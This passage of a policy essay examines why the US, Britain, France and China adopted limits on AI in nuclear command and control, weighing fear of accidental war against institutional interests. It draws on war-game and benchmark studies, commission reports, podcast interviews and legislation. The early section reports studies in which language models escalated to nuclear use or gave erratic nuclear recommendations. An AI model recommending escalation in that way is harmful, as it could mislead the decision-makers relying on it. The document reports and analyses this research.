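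The game's rules strongly influenced these results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game outright, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. Payne also gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the list, and never down. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident raised it to all-out war. Payne's count of who crossed that threshold includes both of these cases, so the 95 percent figure may also include some accidental crossings. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

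Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how language models behave but very little about human leaders. They plausibly attribute the escalation to the models' training on published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

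*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found less nuclear use. It put 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, to eight models and asked every question five times. The models could choose no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the escalation scenarios, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. These figures don't contradict Payne's, because his games gave models many turns in which to use a nuclear weapon and rewarded escalation, whereas the benchmark's questions were separate and their answers weren't scored.

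The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for decision support. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked once wouldn't know that a second attempt might produce the opposite advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee caution. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine. Their study didn't include human experts for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive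 than the advisers a president already has.

The two experiments show that models can give alarming and erratic recommendations. They don't show whether anyone would follow those recommendations, because neither experiment had a human leader consider the model's advice before making the decision.

Both studies appeared in 2026, as did the one on West Point cadets, so they can help justify the limits that the United States, Britain and France announced in 2022 but cannot have motivated them. Officials in 2022 could have known about the false alarms and about older research on automation bias. They could also have read Horowitz and colleagues, who warned in 2019 that operators might surrender their judgement to a machine in a crisis. Payne's study came out before the American report of May 2026, but that report largely repeats the 2022 policy.

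### Could AI make warning safer?

People also make mistakes, sometimes because they trust machines too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Despite their warnings, Horowitz and colleagues think that many uses of automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. Automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. AI might also resolve conflicting readings from two sensors faster than a team of analysts could.

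Airliners, however, fly every day, and engineers learn from each failure. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test warning software on satellite launches, missile tests and simulations. They can't be sure that it will recognise a real attack or dismiss something unfamiliar that resembles one. Horowitz and colleagues concede that automation tends to cope poorly with events its designers did not foresee.

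*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone has to look outside that data to see the error. The argument is convincing for software that uses only the warning sensors. It has less force against a tool that draws on separate information, such as whether Soviet bombers had dispersed or whether the leadership had left Moscow. By the arithmetic above, adding a separate source helps far more than merging the existing ones in a cleverer way. The benefit disappears if the AI's conclusion replaces the sources it came from, because the president would then have one opinion instead of two.

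Supporters also hope that AI could widen a leader's choices. The Arms Control Association fears that commanders will instead receive a list of options written by an algorithm and neglect alternatives that a person would have thought of. The experiments partly support both sides. None of Payne's models ever offered a concession. But when Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A good adviser would do roughly the same with poor options, though coders could match most of these proposals to an option already on the list.

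The case for AI is strongest where people have time to check its work, as in maintenance scheduling or peacetime planning, and weakest in the minutes after an alarm. The case for AI also makes a government's motives harder to judge, because one that sincerely feared accidental war might still leave decision support out of its official limit if it believed the software would help its leaders avoid such a war.

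### One's own accidents and the rival's fears

Fear of an accident in its own forces gives a country reason enough for restraint. A country that launches by mistake will probably suffer retaliation, so it gains from better checks on its warning software even if no other country adopts them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the general point in the 1950s when he wrote that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers "every inducement" to make accidental war less likely.

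A government with this motive would not need to publish its limit. It could write the rules into engineering standards and training manuals, covering practical matters such as how many false alarms to tolerate and how long an officer has to check one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests standards of this sort. It considers an application less risky if, among other things, little depends on it, people have time to review its output, and operators can isolate it when it fails. It also observes that the danger depends on the weapons. A country without vulnerable missile silos is under less pressure to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less likely to cause a launch.

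A state concerned about mutual stability has to consider its rival's mistakes as well as its own. Suppose each of two countries has a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching by accident. The combined risk is about 2 in 1,000. If one country makes its own systems ten times safer, the combined risk falls to 1.1 in 1,000, and it cannot fall below 1 in 1,000 until the other country acts too. If both countries make this improvement, the risk falls to 0.2 in 1,000.

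Each country still gains from adopting safeguards alone if they have no drawbacks, but they may well have some. A slower, more careful warning system could leave less time to retaliate before missiles arrive, and a government may accept that delay only if it trusts its rival not to exploit it. Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries most worried about their ability to strike back to be the most willing to accept risky automation, and in the extreme the same worry becomes an argument for automated retaliation. A rival can create that worry without changing its own command system, for instance by using AI to find submarines. A country's restraint could then depend on its rival's behaviour, even if that restraint began as a purely domestic precaution.

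Mutual stability also requires the rival to know about the limit. Secret safeguards reduce the chance of a mistaken launch, but they do not reassure a rival that suspects a machine is running the other side's warning system. A state concerned about stability would therefore announce its limit and seek a matching one from its rival, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. It would probably want more than a statement about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks among nuclear-armed states on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions in a command system from leading to nuclear escalation.

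## How institutional interests would produce a limit

A president who has never worried about a false alarm may still oppose letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, because it would take away presidential power. If engineers built a system that judged attacks more accurately than any officer, someone worried only about accidents would have a reason to use it, but someone worried about authority would object as much as before, because the president would still lose the decision.

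### Control over the people who hold the weapons

The political scientist Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, adds a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary weapons. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers call the result a trilemma because measures that tighten civilian control can make the other demands harder to meet. For example, if only the president can release the weapons, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president.

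Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, builds on Feaver's work by asking when leaders give officers the ability to use nuclear weapons. Some do it in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some only late in one. Arceneaux calls the last approach assertive control and says it typically comes from leaders' distrust of their own armed forces. Assertive control carries the least risk of escalation in a crisis, but it leaves the country less able to answer a first strike. Leaders who choose it accept that weakness at least partly to keep powerful generals out of nuclear decisions.

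In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan, another political scientist, examines the armed forces themselves. He argues that leaders depend on large organisations, which follow fixed routines, lose sight of their overall goals and compete for money and missions. A service may protect its size and autonomy even when this harms the country. Sagan is responding to his co-author, Kenneth Waltz, who argues that nuclear war would be so destructive that any leader will take care to avoid it.

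His evidence comes from the early Cold War. In the mid-1950s, the command that ran America's nuclear bombers planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed. When analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the danger, officers in the command resisted, fearing outside interference in their operations and embarrassment for the Air Force in Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed these officers and appealed to senior Air Force leaders. Navy leaders were reluctant to sponsor the Polaris submarine missile because they expected it to take money from traditional naval programmes. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, since they thought submarines were for sinking ships. Submarine missiles later became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal.

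Sagan considers the United States a hard test for his theory because its armed forces are professional and answer to strong civilian institutions. The cases are old, and neither concerned automation. Still, the bomber command resisted a change that would have protected its own aircraft, so a military organisation may support or oppose a limit on AI for reasons besides the limit's effect on the risk of war.

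### Heads of government

Christopher Ford, who was doing the job of the State Department's top arms control official in 2020, thinks leaders would refuse to hand a computer "their own most existentially critical trigger-pulling authority". So in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026), he calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". If he is right, each president promised not to do something he would never have done anyway, and we can infer little from the promise about how dangerous either of them thought AI was.

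A commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. It argues that elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to defer to AI, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to let anyone or anything else decide. Both arguments rely on a plausible general view of politicians, but that view is not evidence of what Biden or Xi was thinking.

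Better evidence comes from how earlier presidents treated their own armed forces, at a time when nobody was proposing to let a machine decide. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that there be no more atomic bombings without his explicit authority. According to *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019), he kept control in the following years by not giving the bombs to the military.

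Wellerstein finds that authority to use nuclear weapons now appears to rest with a single head of state in nearly every nuclear-armed country, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Launch Authority* (2017) says that many of the eight nuclear states other than the United States involve more than one decision-maker. Both descriptions can fit the same country. In Russia, as Arceneaux describes it, the president makes the decision, but the procedure also requires the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to take part. Sharing authority would not make leaders more willing to hand the decision to a machine, because everyone who has a say in it would lose that say.

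Ford's argument is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation for the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from the president. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times until the mid-1970s. By 1968 a plan called for "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could retaliate against only one of the two countries.

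Eisenhower agreed to this reluctantly, and he gave the authority to officers whom he wanted briefed on "the letter and the spirit" of his instructions. The arrangement let a president take back command once communications returned. It is therefore weak evidence that he would have trusted a machine, but it shows that a leader will share even this power if an enemy could otherwise prevent retaliation by striking Washington.

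Ford makes an exception for a war that has already become all-out. He suggests there may then be some logic in letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons by itself, much as sailors set a ship's defensive guns to automatic when missiles are approaching. He admits that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement. His claim about leaders is therefore much more convincing for the decision to start a nuclear war than for decisions after one has begun.

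Leaders also have a reason to want AI in the earlier steps. Ford believes that a president with only minutes to respond to an attack must choose from a fairly limited set of prepared options, with little chance to add or remove targets. Software might let the president design an alternative and see roughly how many civilians it would kill. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* warns that presidents may make concessions to military expertise, which weakens their control in practice. A president who resented that dependence would have good reason to forbid a machine from giving the order but encourage using AI to draft options.

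### Armed services and Strategic Command

A limit on launch authority does not change military roles or procedures. Officers still assess warnings, planners still prepare options and crews still carry out orders. The armed forces can also still buy AI for most other purposes.

In October 2024, General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI gives "decision advantage" and called for "a human decision in the loop to maximize the adoption of these capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). He presented human involvement as a way to use more AI. An official worried mainly about accidents would more naturally have said that the human is there to catch the machine's errors. Cotton may well have meant both, since officers will adopt software more readily if they trust the safeguards around it.

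His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been just as keen. In remarks reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for work that includes planning and command and control "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He also said that AI should preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation, which is a concern about stability. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Correll, speaking at his command's annual symposium, described the Pentagon as modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. He listed these as separate tasks, so the remark does not show that the AI is going into NC3.

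The commanders seem to have considerable freedom to decide. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, "as far as we can tell", the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether and how AI should go into NC3 (quoted in Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Classified guidance may exist. If it doesn't, the armed forces have a public promise about the final decision but few written rules about the software used before it. This is close to what Sagan's theory predicts they would want.

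Armed forces may also have little to gain from automating the launch decision. AI Frontiers points out that conventional war involves thousands of moving targets, while nuclear targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions. A secret nuclear project probably wouldn't appear in published requests, so the study is better evidence of what the Chinese military openly wants than of everything it is doing. If armed forces don't want AI for launch decisions, they give up nothing by accepting a limit on it.

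### Diplomats and legislators

Diplomats can negotiate a promise about launch authority without asking their defence ministry to cancel anything, and a summit statement on it gives both governments something to announce. Shanahan calls automated launch "relatively easy to proscribe" compared with AI's subtler effects on intelligence and advice.

A limit also gives diplomats a standard to hold rivals to. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, complains that Beijing is building military AI "while declining to define the limits". China could reply that Washington has never said which actions count as "critical" to a nuclear decision. A vague standard suits both governments because each can criticise the other without changing its own forces.

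Diplomats may still be sincere about preventing accidental war. Shanahan sees the Biden-Xi agreement as a first step, and an agreement that requires little may be the only way to begin work on a more demanding one. A diplomat who wanted that would press for talks about what the words mean, which one who wanted only the announcement would have no reason to do.

Legislators gain a safeguard that voters can see and understand. AI Frontiers cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and argues that an elected leader who proposed trusting it with nuclear war would soon lose power. Lin (2025) used the chatbot Perplexity to search for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022, and found that views from outside the US military were predominantly negative. A chatbot search is a rough way to measure opinion, and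 people who publish on nuclear weapons are not typical voters. Still, opposing nuclear launches by AI looks very safe for a politician.

A law also gives the legislature a role in an area it has little control over. Wellerstein notes that even democracies often make NC3 policy through internal military or executive rules rather than legislation. Congress cannot overrule a president's launch order, but it can legislate a principle about how others carry it out. Congress could stop there if it wanted only the credit, but to gain more control it would also ask for reports, inspections or the power to withhold money, all of which the armed forces would probably resist.

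### When organisations want more automation

Military organisations often like automation, which can save staff, speed up operations and justify new spending. Strategic Command's statements do not suggest that it is trying to keep machines out. This is consistent with Sagan's theory, which predicts that armed services will resist whatever threatens their missions, budgets or autonomy, not that they will always resist technology. Software that helps a warning centre process more data probably threatens none of these, but a system that made missile crews unnecessary, or allowed outsiders to audit the warning centre's mistakes, would threaten at least one.

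Fear of losing control can also create support for automated launch. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that players who feared a total breakdown of command and control often wanted algorithms to decide when to strike back. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a reprinted magazine article, describes the games as short and stressful by design and says the players rarely explained how such a system would work. Players also have no office or career to protect. The games are therefore evidence that automated launch is tempting under pressure, but not that a real leader would approve it.

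The outcome should depend on whether leaders expect to survive an attack and whether they trust their officers. Leaders who expect to survive and stay in contact can keep the decision to themselves. If they fear that an attack will kill them or cut them off, but trust their officers, they can give commanders advance authority to launch, as Eisenhower did. Advance authority is relatively cheap, since Feaver and Geers estimate that communications able to withstand every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive. But a commander with advance authority must be able to launch without a code from above, and could therefore make an unauthorised launch look legitimate.

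Leaders who fear both an attack and their own officers have the most reason to automate. A machine can carry out their instructions after they die without giving any general the power to start a war. The wish to keep authority normally makes leaders resist automation, but in this case it gives them a reason to adopt it. They would still have to trust the machine, and they may trust it too much when the technology is new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does.

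States also do not settle these questions permanently. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they have moved "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures" depending on how urgent they think retaliation would be. A state might therefore restrict automation in one decade and seek it in the next, even if its leaders' basic motive has not changed.

### What to expect from each motive

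The table shows how a state would probably behave if one motive dominated. The last column is a judgement of how well the evidence distinguishes between the motives.

| Evidence | If the main motive is fear of accidental war | If the main motive is institutional interests | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the limit | Covers warning and advice as well as the order to launch | Covers the final order and leaves decision support free | Medium |
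| Insistence on reciprocity | Keeps cheap safeguards alone, but wants real changes in the rival's forces too | Keeps its own limit regardless, and is content if the rival endorses similar words | Medium |
| Willingness to bear cost | Accepts slower procedures or gives up useful software to reduce errors | Accepts the limit while it costs little authority, money or freedom of action | High |
| Shared definitions | Wants precise terms that both sides apply in the same way | Prefers terms that each side can interpret for itself | Medium |
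| Openness to inspection | Offers some proof of its safeguards if it can protect its secrets | Resists scrutiny, including by its own legislature | Medium |
| Behaviour when the threat grows | Adds checks against false alarms, unless it comes to fear losing the ability to retaliate | Leaders keep the final order unless they fear that an attack will kill them first, while the armed forces ask for more automation | Low |

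Some burdensome safeguards also protect a president's authority, so adopting one does not by itself show that the president fears an accident. Electronic locks on weapons reduce the risk of an accident, but they also stop officers from launching without permission, and Arceneaux lists them among the tools of assertive control. A president who imposed them could be worried about accidents or about unauthorized launches. A rule giving officers a minimum time to check every alarm would be stronger evidence of concern about accidents, because it would do almost nothing for the president's power and might leave less time to retaliate.

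It also matters whether the people who adopt a restriction give up anything themselves. A president may lose nothing personally by making the Air Force give up a planning tool, but does lose something by accepting a delay in receiving warnings. The best evidence of a concern about accidents would be a safeguard that makes errors less likely, adds nothing to its adopters' authority and requires them to give up something they value.

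The breadth of a limit is not conclusive evidence of why a state adopted it. A limit that covers warning and planning could come from fear of a false alarm, but it would also protect the jobs of warning officers and planners. Resistance to inspection is ambiguous too. Sagan expects that leaders in new nuclear states, especially military leaders, would not want to discuss sensitive details of their forces with the United States, for fear of exposing both nuclear vulnerabilities and organisational weaknesses. Hiding a vulnerability may be necessary for deterrence, while hiding a weakness may only save a general from embarrassment, and an outsider would see the same refusal in either case.

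The last row is the least useful because, under each motive, a growing threat gives a state reasons both to keep its limit and to loosen it. False alarms become more dangerous, but so do delays in retaliating. If a state loosened its limit in a crisis, its rival would learn that it was frightened, but little about why it had adopted the limit.

### Why motives are hard to infer

Evidence helps identify a motive only if it is more likely under one motive than under the other. Suppose an observer starts out thinking fear of accidents and institutional interests are equally likely to be the main reason for a limit. The chances in this table's middle columns are invented for illustration.

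| What the observer sees | Chance of seeing it if the motive is fear of accidents | Chance of seeing it if the motive is institutional | Revised chance that the motive is fear of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise that humans will decide | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The state adopts a safeguard that is costly and does not protect authority | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| The state declines to adopt such a safeguard | 60% | 95% | 39% |

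Adopting the costly safeguard changes the observer's opinion a great deal, while the public promise barely changes it because almost any government would make one. Declining the safeguard is weaker evidence that a government does not fear accidents, since one that sincerely does may have decided that the safeguard costs too much or would not work.

The calculation also assumes that a government has one main motive. A president may want to keep authority, while early-warning officers worry about false alarms and diplomats want an agreement. The resulting text may combine these motives, so it could be broad because of the officers and vague because of the diplomats. It makes more sense to ask which parts of a limit would disappear without a given motive. For example, any restriction on warning software would disappear if nobody feared accidents.

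Officials' own explanations are weak evidence of their motives. An official who wanted only to keep power would still talk about the danger of accidents, because an appeal to self-interest would not persuade others. Officials may also believe what they say. Sagan draws on the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that members of an organisation tend to see the world through its categories. An officer who has spent a career in missile warning may sincerely think that anything that benefits the warning command also benefits the country.

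Private records are more useful, because the speakers have less reason to impress the public. At a secret meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower discussed letting commanders fire nuclear air-defence weapons, a policy that could threaten the territory of allied countries. According to the notes, he recalled Clausewitz's view of war as a political act and said that "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control". That remark, at least, was about who would control the weapons, not about accidents.

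Historians waited a long time for evidence like this, and Feaver and Geers say that documents released since 1998 have filled only some of the gaps in the record of advance launch authority. If records about the AI limits of the 2020s stay secret for as long, outsiders will have to judge motives mainly by what states do, much of which is also secret.

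## How the US limit was written

On ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* in March 2026, two former officials described how the American limit came about. Chris McGuire recalled proposing it while he worked at the White House. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, described how it became policy. We can check parts of their story against a commission's report, a public event in 2022 and the texts of several bills.

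### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defense act for fiscal 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chairman. The Commission's 2021 final report, which includes the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, urged the government to affirm "existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Commission wanted this statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review and similar commitments from Russia and China. *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, a column in The Cipher Brief, counted this among the Commission's most dramatic recommendations.

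The existing policy did not concern AI. The Commission took it from a 2020 Pentagon handbook, under which a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President". The National Security Council put this authority into writing in 1948, and the Pentagon restated it in a 2024 report to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Council was settling which person would decide, but the Commission read the rule as requiring that a person make the decision.

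The Commission's reasons were newer and mostly about stability. A public statement might make rivals less afraid of a sudden AI-enabled American strike and encourage them to make the same pledge. The Commission compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country builds a risky automated system because it suspects the others are doing so, although all would be safer if none did. Countries that trusted each other's restraint would have less reason to build one. The Commission conceded that nobody could verify such pledges and, in a footnote, that they would probably not sway leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

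Following the recommendation would have required very little of the armed forces. In another footnote, the Commission endorsed using AI for early warning, detecting launches and combining data from several sensors, which might eliminate some false detections. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

### The sentence in the posture review

In mid-2021 McGuire suggested that the administration state that it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers Defense Department officials reacting along the lines of "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He told ChinaTalk that the statement "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". McGuire had worked with the Commission before he joined the White House, so his proposal and its recommendation aren't independent signs of concern inside the government.

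Vaddi remembers a similar mood among nuclear specialists. They were worried about delayed and increasingly expensive weapons programmes, the size of the arsenal, and what China and Russia might do, and did not see what difference AI made. But he also said that the review's drafters and the leaders who approved it wanted it to mention AI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sentence slipped through, unless the White House wanted it and the Pentagon didn't mind. Vaddi deferred to McGuire as the one more involved at the time.

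A public event a week after the review came out fits McGuire's account. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, hosted three officials who had worked on the review, followed by four outside experts. They discussed China's growing arsenal, the cancellation of a nuclear cruise missile for submarines and whether to replace ageing land-based missiles. Nobody mentioned AI or a human in the loop, even when the moderator asked each expert what had surprised them most. Robert Soofer, who oversaw the previous review in 2018, said that going over the basics takes a lot of senior officials' energy and attention. This is weak evidence, though, because journalists chose most of the questions and people rarely argue about a sentence no one opposes.

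The event also allows a comparison with Biden's proposed sole-purpose declaration. He had campaigned on declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, which would have narrowed the circumstances in which the United States threatened to use them. Officials consulted allies for months, in what Richard Johnson of the Pentagon called "nuclear speed dating". Each department had its preferred option, several allies were unhappy with the idea, and Biden put it off. The AI sentence, if McGuire is right, met little more than puzzlement. Much of the known opposition to the declaration came from allies, so the comparison isn't direct evidence of what the Pentagon would resist.

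Vaddi said that Britain and France adopted versions of the American commitment later in 2022, but the three countries' joint paper came out in the summer, before the posture review was published in October. Leonor Tomero, who had worked on the review at the Pentagon, told the Atlantic Council audience that the classified version was finished in the spring, after about eight months. If that version already contained the sentence, Vaddi has the order right. By Tomero's account, the review also began soon after McGuire made his suggestion, which supports Vaddi's dates.

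According to Vaddi, the sentence appears in a paragraph on unintended nuclear escalation, including the accidental use of a weapon. Someone concerned mainly with presidential power would more naturally have put it in a passage about who may order a strike. But if most officials paid the sentence little attention, its placement reflects the thinking of the few who cared about it.

### A text wider than the proposal

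The Commission's recommendation and McGuire's proposal were both about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published sentence also covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Neither McGuire nor Vaddi explained who added those words, or why. They are the part of the sentence most likely to reflect a fear of false alarms, because a president who only wanted to keep the final decision would not need them. If Pentagon officials added them, they took the danger more seriously than McGuire remembers. If those officials only accepted the words, they may have expected "critical" to exempt any software they wanted to use.

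McGuire reads the limit narrowly. He complained that people misstate it as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and will greatly improve early warning and detection. He says only the decision to use nuclear weapons has to stay with the president, and he cares mostly about the first use. Once nuclear weapons have been launched, he expects leaders to delegate decisions and AI to make many of them, possibly including decisions to use more nuclear weapons.

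Vaddi imagined a future, perhaps 30 years away, in which a president approves a strike option and autonomous weapons already near the enemy's forces carry it out without separate approval for each target. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system can do this now, and he left open whether every weapon would need a human decision.

A foreign government could reasonably think that question was already settled in the review, since the sentence also covers carrying out the president's orders. Yet two former officials who helped make or promote the policy talk as if the firm part of it were the president's first decision. Their opinions do not bind the government, but they suggest how its lawyers might read the text under pressure.

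### Why the Pentagon found the idea strange

We would expect an official who thought automated launch was obviously dangerous to ask, "Why would anyone do that?" The Commission believed that Americans already widely accepted the norm of human authorisation, and officials who shared that view would have found it odd to announce the norm. On this reading, the Pentagon feared an accident as much as McGuire did but did not see why a statement was needed.

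But an official who took presidential authority for granted might have asked the same question, and so might one who saw no military use for automated launch. McGuire comes close to the last view. He thinks that keeping the decision human means a very stressful few minutes for the United States, and that removing people would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". Any of these officials would have been puzzled, so we can't infer from the question which kind McGuire met.

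It does suggest that the Pentagon was accepting a limit on something it had no plans to do. McGuire and his colleagues also spent a lot of time asking what else should stay under human control, and found no clear answer. He attributed this to the direction of the technology and to the military advantage of automation, which he said creates "reasonable discomfort within DoD about drawing red lines anywhere else".

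That pattern fits institutional interests well, but it doesn't rule out a sincere fear of accidents, because the Commission wanted AI in early warning partly to eliminate false alarms.

The evidence so far suggests that people proposed the limit because they feared escalation and hoped that rivals would copy it. The Commission had both motives, and McGuire said that his side had planned from the start to seek a commitment from China. A government interested only in presidential authority had little need for a public sentence about AI, because that authority was already written policy. The Pentagon seems to have let the sentence through because it threatened no programme, budget or mission.

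Vaddi's further reason was that nuclear use is "inherently a political decision" that should draw on a president's own experience and feelings. This objection is not simply self-interested, and it would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. He pointed out that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without any AI.

Much of this depends on the memories of two men who support the policy, one of whom was describing his own idea. McGuire was recalling conversations from almost five years earlier. He paraphrased the officials without naming them or giving their rank, and those who found his proposal weird may remember the conversation differently. "Bigger fish to fry" is his explanation of why other people didn't object. The story also makes him look far-sighted, since he said everyone now thinks about this risk daily. But someone trying to make the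 policy sound important would be unlikely to admit that it slipped through, so that part of his account is easier to believe.

### Congress in 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 members of Congress tried to make the policy law. Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a matching one in the Senate. They wanted to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023).

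The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined that control as human control over selecting and engaging targets and over the time, place and manner of use. It did not restrict AI in warning systems.

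The bill's nine findings quote the Commission and the posture review, but the sponsors' own arguments are mostly moral and legal. The sponsors cite the laws of war, the millions of deaths a large nuclear war would cause, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic that robots lack compassion. None of the findings mentions a false alarm or an accidental launch. In a press release reprinted by Framingham Source, a local news site, Markey said that humans alone should have the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots". Lieu came closer to a safety argument when he warned that AI was developing extremely fast and that its future was unclear.

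*Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* (Kasperowicz, 2023) reported that Lieu proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that summer requiring meaningful human control over any nuclear launch. Markey offered an amendment based on his own bill, according to Fox News. Neither amendment seems to have become law, since the advocacy group Encode said in late 2024 that no law had governed AI in nuclear weapons until then. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) as defunct.

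A milder version succeeded the next year. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2025 declared it US policy to keep a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions. The Senate's bill had no such provision, but the Senate Armed Services Committee discussed AI in the accompanying report. Since 2022 the Pentagon had been conducting a fail-safe review of how error, accident or unauthorised action could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Senate Drives a Nuclear Spending Spree*, the committee wanted to extend this review to find out where AI could help. It suggested using AI to protect communications and warning networks, plan strikes with less collateral damage, and model how weapons work.

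Congress combined the two texts in section 1638. The first half is a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion. It repeats the Senate committee's list of uses almost word for word and calls them "opportunities". It also says the government must take particular care that AI does not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The second half is the House's declaration, with "positive human actions" in place of "human in the loop", as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024) notes.

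The policy statement reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is longer than the clause advocates usually quote. It protects how weapons function and how messages from command authorities are checked, as well as human action in carrying out the president's decisions. These safeguards all concern the weapons and the order to use them, so the full text does not extend the limit on AI to warning or advice.

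| | 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Would have barred spending | Declares a policy |
| Main restriction | No launch or targeting by autonomous systems without meaningful human control | AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out orders |
| AI in warning and planning | Does not mention it | Welcomes it, with care |
| Outcome | Lapsed | Became law in December 2024 |

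Vaddi considers the new phrase stronger than the posture review because it implies that every commander who carries out part of a nuclear order must take some action. It may be stronger in the number of people it requires to act. But the review already covered critical actions in executing the order, and it also covered actions that inform the order, which section 1638 leaves out.

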